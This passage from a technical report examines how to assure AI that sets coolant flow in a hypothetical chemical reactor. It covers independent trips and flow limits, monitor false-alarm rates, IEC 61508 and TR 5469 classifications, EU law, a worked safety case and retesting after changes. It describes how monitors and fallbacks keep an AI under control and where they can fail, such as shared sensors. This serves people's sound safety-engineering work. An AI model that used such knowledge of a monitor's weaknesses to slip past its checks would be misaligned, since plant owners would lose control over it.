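Even the imaginary reactor may need cooling after a trip. If leftover material warmed the contents by 0.2 °C a minute without coolant, they would rise from 200 °C to 220 °C in 100 minutes. A trip test that ends when the feed valve closes would pass, although the reactor would still reach the hazardous temperature if nobody restored cooling. For such a process, the test has to continue until the plant can stay safe unaided. It should also include a power failure, because the fallback's pump needs electricity too.

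### Objections and replies

Plant managers may worry most about needless interventions. A checker that reads the temperature every minute makes about 526,000 checks a year. If one reading in 10,000 is falsely high, the checker interrupts the AI about 53 times a year. Requiring two of three sensors to agree reduces this to about once in 60 years if their errors are independent, but only to about five times a year if a tenth of the errors are shared. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes scoring a monitor on how much safety it adds, how much hazard remains and how much it reduces availability. An owner who tracks all three is less likely to respond to false alarms by quietly loosening the limits.

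Another objection is that protection encourages owners to accept a worse AI, which triggers the trip more often. The table at the start of this section already allows 20 dangerous setpoints a year. A flow limit that acts that often no longer counts as a rarely used function under IEC 61508, so its grade depends on its rate of dangerous failures per hour. Owners can best guard against this by logging every intervention. If the AI is allowed 20 a year and causes 10 in the first month, the owner can reduce its authority before an accident happens.

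Limits can also be too tight or too loose. With α = 0.01 in the reactor's barrier, the AI may not go below 90 litres a minute at 180 °C, so it can save very little energy. With α = 0.2, it can hold the flow at 60 until the temperature reaches 188 °C, which leaves little margin if a reading arrives late. Every value of α trades energy savings against safety margin. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) offers a similar single setting, which ranges from permissive to early intervention. Google deliberately kept its AI within a narrow range at first and accepted smaller savings. Starting with a narrow range makes sense for a plant too, because wasting some energy is better than risking a reactor.

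The hardest objection to answer is that a simple fallback may not exist. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) points out that it is often difficult to design a fallback that does not need machine learning to work out what is happening. This is a serious problem for a robot that relies on cameras, but much less so for a reactor with a thermometer. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests asking early whether engineers can describe a safe and useful operating region in terms that are easier to assure than the AI. If they cannot, the safety claim again depends on tests of the AI itself.

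## What do standards and laws require, and how is evidence kept valid?

An owner who has tested the imaginary reactor's AI and fitted an independent trip still has to satisfy regulators, insurers and customers. A law binds the people it names from a fixed date, while a standard becomes binding only when a law, a regulator or a contract refers to it. Many engineers follow standards even when they don't have to, because an agreed method is easier to defend.

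| Instrument | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, functional safety | Nobody by itself | 2010 edition current, third edition close to publication |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, AI and functional safety | Nobody; it is guidance | Published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, its successor | Nobody yet | Draft |
| IEC 62443, industrial security | Nobody by itself | Published in parts |
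| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers and others who supply machinery | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| prEN 50742, protecting machine safety from corrupted data | Nobody yet | Draft |
| EU AI Act, rules for listed high-risk systems | Providers and users of those systems | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly makers of connected products | As adopted, reporting duties from 11 September 2026 and most others from 11 December 2027 |
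| Guidance from CISA and its partners | Nobody; it is voluntary | Published in December 2025 |
| AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency | Nobody; it is voluntary | Published in 2023 |

No finished standard in the table sets specific requirements for testing a neural network that helps to control a plant.

### IEC 61508 and its new edition

IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive, according to *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), by the software company Gofore. Following it therefore creates no legal presumption that a product complies with EU law. Suppliers still use it widely and often pay outside assessors to check their components against it.

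Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. IEC (2026) lists changes to the general part, including more detailed rules on staff competence and on the independence of the people who check safety work. The hazard analysis must consider human factors and security, but the standard refers readers to other standards, such as IEC 62443, for security measures. For the software part, IEC (2026) lists new requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to see whether it broke anything.

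The new edition also mentions AI, though cautiously. It uses three technology classes from TR 5469:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the software with existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra methods that fill the gap.
- Class III: no known set of methods is enough.

*BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, from the British national standards body BSI, includes a draft scope for the general part of the standard. The draft applies to class I software, applies to class II software only in combination with TS 22440, and does not apply to class III software. The final wording may differ.

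TS 22440 was not ready when the vote closed. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, says the first part of TS 22440 sets requirements for AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI used to design safety functions. According to ISO/IEC, comments on a draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026. If the final scope matches the draft, the new IEC 61508 could appear before TS 22440, which it relies on for class II.

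A note in the BSI draft allows hardware to have a SIL whatever class of software it runs, including class III. This could easily mislead buyers, because a supplier could truthfully describe a controller as SIL 2 while it runs a neural network that no standard covers. The grade would cover the circuits but not the network's decisions.

### Where the reactor's AI fits

TR 5469 also sorts AI by how it is used. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The examples below are for the imaginary reactor.

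| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A neural network decides when to trip |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot | AI looks for faults in the trip's sensor |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while developing the safety system, with (B1) or without (B2) automated decisions | AI helps to write the trip's program |
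| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | AI sets the coolant flow |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it cannot affect it | AI predicts energy bills from exported data |

The reactor's AI is at level C because its setpoints change how often the trip has to act. At levels A1 to C, the scheme allows only training that is complete before the system goes into use, and it has no adequate method for class III technology. Under the scheme, deep-learning models are expected to fall into class II or III. At level D, existing safety standards are enough for any class, and the model may learn while it runs.

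Owners therefore have a strong incentive to classify an AI as level D. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an AI for refuelling ships with hydrogen. It estimates the size of a leak from early sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act before an emergency shutdown is needed. The paper classifies the AI as level D because a separate, conventional controller triggers the shutdown independently of the AI's predictions.

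That classification is open to question. The AI is meant to reduce the number of emergency shutdowns, and TR 5469's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. If operators learned to trust forecasts that were too low, they would leave more leaks for the shutdown to handle. The AI and the shutdown also use the same sensors in this design, so one faulty sensor could give both wrong readings. The separate shutdown is a sound choice, but an assessor should still check how the AI changes the demands on it.

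### What EU law requires

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical production is not on that list, so the Act's rules could cover a water company's AI but not the imaginary reactor's. Existing laws on workplace safety and major chemical hazards apply to the reactor whether or not it uses AI.

These high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt (2026) identify further duties that matter for machines in service. The system must keep logs, resist tampering and have a stop procedure that halts it in a safe state. Its provider must also keep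 evaluating whether it still complies. The privacy think tank FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists European Commission guidance on risk management, quality management and monitoring after sale as still to come in July 2026.

The original AI Act would have applied its requirements directly to high-risk AI in machines. The Omnibus moved those requirements into the Machinery Regulation, according to a UK government memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. The Commission still has to write them, in follow-up laws called delegated acts. The regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027, so a robot maker may have to comply with its general safety requirements before the specific ones for AI exist. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act where these cover the same requirements, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

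The Machinery Regulation also requires that a machine's connections do not lead to hazardous situations. The draft standard prEN 50742 is meant to turn this into technical measures. Beuster and colleagues, who measured safety messages over wireless links, describe its security levels, which depend on the physical consequences of corrupted data:

| Level | Threat | Typical protection |
|---|---|---|
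| 0 | None that matters for safety, for example because the equipment is isolated | None needed for safety |
| 1 | Accidents and low-effort interference | Basic integrity checks and controlled access |
| 2 | Deliberate manipulation by moderately capable attackers | Authenticated access, protected messages, a record of changes |
| 3 | Sophisticated attackers in highly connected systems | Several layers of defence, strong cryptography, close monitoring |

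A fourth level is possible for the most exposed and critical systems. If the reactor's owner borrowed this scheme, the hardwired trip might need only level 0, while a flow limit that someone could change over the network would need level 2 or 3. The Cyber Resilience Act sets basic security requirements for connected products, including secure design and handling weaknesses found after sale. Beuster and colleagues note that the Act does not explicitly address how an intrusion could defeat a safety function. IEC 62443 covers the security of the whole plant.

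### The joint government guidance

The voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners is written for plant owners and recommends an order for testing. Owners should begin on equipment built for tests, using simple, low-fidelity set-ups on which tests can be repeated quickly. As the system matures, they should move to more realistic set-ups, including hardware-in-the-loop, that are still separate from production. The AI should enter the live plant for further tests only after sufficient testing on these set-ups. Virtual controllers can speed up testing when physical effects do not need modelling.

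The agencies advise owners to limit AI that controls equipment without a human in the loop, partly because of delays. Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. Owners should decide in advance what level of poor AI performance triggers that return, and their safety and emergency procedures should cover the new ways the AI can fail.

Several of the recommendations also help keep test evidence valid. Owners should list every AI component and everything that relies on it, and log its inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. Contracts should require suppliers to explain what AI a product contains, report signs that the AI can give improper advice, and let the operator switch it off. Without such terms, a supplier could add or change an AI feature in a controller, and the owner might never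 know that earlier tests no longer applied.

The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly fit office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. The three technical documents they highlight all concern cybersecurity. The guidance does not define how much testing is "sufficient", so the owner must decide. A human in the loop adds little protection if the alarms have failed without anyone noticing, as happened in Ohio in 2003.

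### A short safety case for the reactor

A safety case can supply the missing numbers. For example, its top claim might be that the contents reach 220 °C no more than once in 2,000 years at this plant, with these operators and this version of the AI. These figures are invented, but the amounts of testing follow from the statistical rule used earlier.

| Part | Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
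| AI model | It sends no more than 8 dangerous setpoints a year, including those caused by bad data | Replay and simulation; four and a half months of shadow running without one |
| PLC | Its minimum-flow limit lets through no more than 1 dangerous setpoint in 100 | 300 successful tests on the real PLC |
| Network | Old data or a lost link leads to full cooling, and heavy traffic does not stop the PLC | Hardware tests with recorded delays, restarts and cut links |
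| Operator | Restores cooling in at least 9 of 10 pump failures | 30 successful simulator runs, with an alarm that the AI cannot alter |
| Trip | Fails no more than once in 200 demands | 600 successful tests and an inspection of the wiring |
| Independence | No single fault defeats several of these parts | A review of the plant's drawings |

The reactor loses its cooling through equipment failure 0.1 times a year. The operator and the trip then both have to fail:

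0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00005 times a year.

For dangerous setpoints, the flow limit and the trip have to fail. The operator gets no credit here, because whatever misled the AI may also have misled the operator:

8 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.0004 times a year.

The total is 0.00045, or about once in 2,200 years, so the claim holds by a small margin.

The weakest assumption is that the AI and the limit fail independently. The reactor needs more coolant when the feed is higher, so suppose the PLC calculates its minimum coolant flow from the same feed meter that the AI uses. If the meter reads low, the AI chooses a coolant setpoint that is too low, and the limit allows it. If only one dangerous setpoint in 100 arises this way, the limit allows about 2% of dangerous setpoints instead of 1%, and the hazard occurs about once in 1,200 years. The 300 tests of the limit would not reveal this if the testers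 always supplied a correct feed reading. The owner could give the PLC its own feed meter, or fix the minimum at a flow that is enough for the highest feed allowed, which wastes some energy.

### What three changes invalidate

The safety case covers a specific version of the AI, a network and a group of operators, so a change to any of them can invalidate some of its evidence.

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that survives | Tests to rerun |
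|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the model | The rate of dangerous setpoints; operator results, if the AI's display or advice changes | Trip and flow limit; network, if the messages and traffic stay the same | Replay, simulation with all known failures, units and timestamps at the gateway, shadow running |
| Technicians install a new network switch | Delays, overload and restarts; the alarm, if it crosses the switch | The model's results with correct, timely data; the hardwired trip | Hardware tests with the new switch; fallback and alarm tests after installation |
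| One operator replaces two on the night shift | Operator response times | All the equipment tests | Simulator sessions with one person, at night, with trouble on another unit |

The model update takes the longest to retest, because four and a half months of shadow running have to start again. If the supplier retrains the model every month, the clean record can never be longer than a month, which supports a limit of only 36 dangerous setpoints a year. The calculated hazard rate then rises to about once in 540 years, even if the new models are as good as the old one.

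Testing the flow limit more would recover the claim faster than testing the AI for longer. With 3,000 successful tests of the limit instead of 300, the owner could claim that it lets through no more than one dangerous setpoint in 1,000. At a minute each, the tests take just over two days on an automated rig. The hazard rate falls to about once in 4,300 years, even with monthly retraining. This works only if the PLC has its own feed meter, because a shared meter would defeat the limit no matter how many tests the limit had passed.

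A new switch that looks like a direct replacement can have different delays, restart more slowly or connect parts of the network that used to be separate. At Hatch, nobody involved in the software update expected it to reach the control system. Technicians should therefore also check which devices can communicate through the new switch.

The staffing change does not alter any machine, but if the lone operator restores cooling in time in only 70% of cases, the hazard occurs about once in 1,800 years and the top claim fails. Maintenance staff cuts could make the hazard even more frequent. If hidden faults cause most of the trip's failures and staff test it half as often, its failure probability doubles to 0.01, and the hazard then occurs about once in 1,100 years.

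### Approving changes in advance

Repeating the whole approval for every small update would discourage useful repairs. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test each one and what the risks are. Once the regulator has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them and had them assessed at the start.

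For the reactor, such a plan might allow retraining on new plant data if the model's inputs, outputs and limits stay the same and the new version passes every earlier test. Adding a sensor to the inputs, or letting the AI choose lower flows, would fall outside the plan and require a new assessment.

Plans of this kind cover changes that someone makes on purpose. Eide and Holt, who work at the company Wybe Labs, also want to detect changes that nobody intended. Their proposal, written for robots, treats approval as covering a region B of tested behaviour and conditions instead of a single point. If S(t) is the system's state at time t, its distance from that region is

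Δ(t) = d(S(t), B),

which is zero inside the region and grows as the system moves away from it. No instrument can measure this distance directly, so they would track several indicators of the model, its abilities, its work and its surroundings. The size and kind of the deviation would determine the response, from closer monitoring to suspension.

Suppose the reactor's approved region includes up to 5% of the alternative raw material, and a change of supplier raises its share to 40%. Eide and Holt call for a new approval after gradual changes in surroundings but would not reduce the system's authority. That seems too lenient for a reactor, because in the earlier example this change made a model that detects dangerous temperature rises 14 times as likely to miss one. The owner should narrow the AI's limits until the new tests are complete.

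Eide and Holt's rules for restoring authority are stricter. At first, a person must confirm each important action a suspended system takes. The system then goes through a supervised trial and an audit. The new tests must include every confirmed failure. Eide and Holt argue that systems need a clear way to regain authority because operators who expect a permanent ban have a reason to hide problems. They have not tested the framework on real or simulated data, and they leave others to set its alarm thresholds.

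Those thresholds are hard to set when dangerous events are rare. The reactor's safety case allows 8 dangerous setpoints a year, or about 0.67 a month. If the owner restricts the AI after three in one month, chance alone will cause at least one needless restriction in about 31% of years. With a threshold of four, this falls to about 6%. But if the true rate rises to 40 a year, there is only a 43% chance that the first month will reach the threshold of four. The owner therefore also needs earlier signs, such as the age of the readings, the share of each raw material and how often the flow limit acts.

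### Should anyone certify AI components?

Certification could help a small water company that cannot build the seven test stages described earlier, because an outside assessor could examine a product once for many customers. Certification also matters where conventional equipment cannot do the job. Flehmig and colleagues point out that a conventional controller may not handle images reliably. If only AI can spot a person behind a machine, refusing to certify any AI could leave that person unprotected.

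The car industry has gone further than process plants, with a document on AI, ISO/PAS 8800, that works alongside its general safety standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of AI that estimates a battery's charge, explains that engineers first decide where the ordinary standard still applies, then assign separate safety requirements to the AI system.

Opponents can argue that certifying a component implies more than anyone has shown, because the AI's failure rate depends on the plant around it. Retraining can make the certificate out of date within a month, and no agreed method exists for certifying class III technology.

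A common compromise is to certify a simpler monitor instead of the AI component. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes this for cars, pairing a hard-to-verify AI component with a verified way to reach a safe state and a monitor that meets a lower safety grade. However, the monitor cannot provide all the required risk reduction by itself. If a function may fail only once in 10,000 demands and the monitor misses one failure in 100, the AI or another layer must still reduce the risk by a factor of 100.

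For a plant like the reactor, an assessor's time is better used to certify the trip and the flow limit, which are simple and rarely change. The AI still needs an assessment, but of a narrower claim, such as that it produces no more than 8 dangerous setpoints a year with stated inputs and raw materials. Other plants could use that claim only if they could show that the same conditions hold there. A camera system with no simple backup is harder to assess because the standard that should explain how is still a draft.
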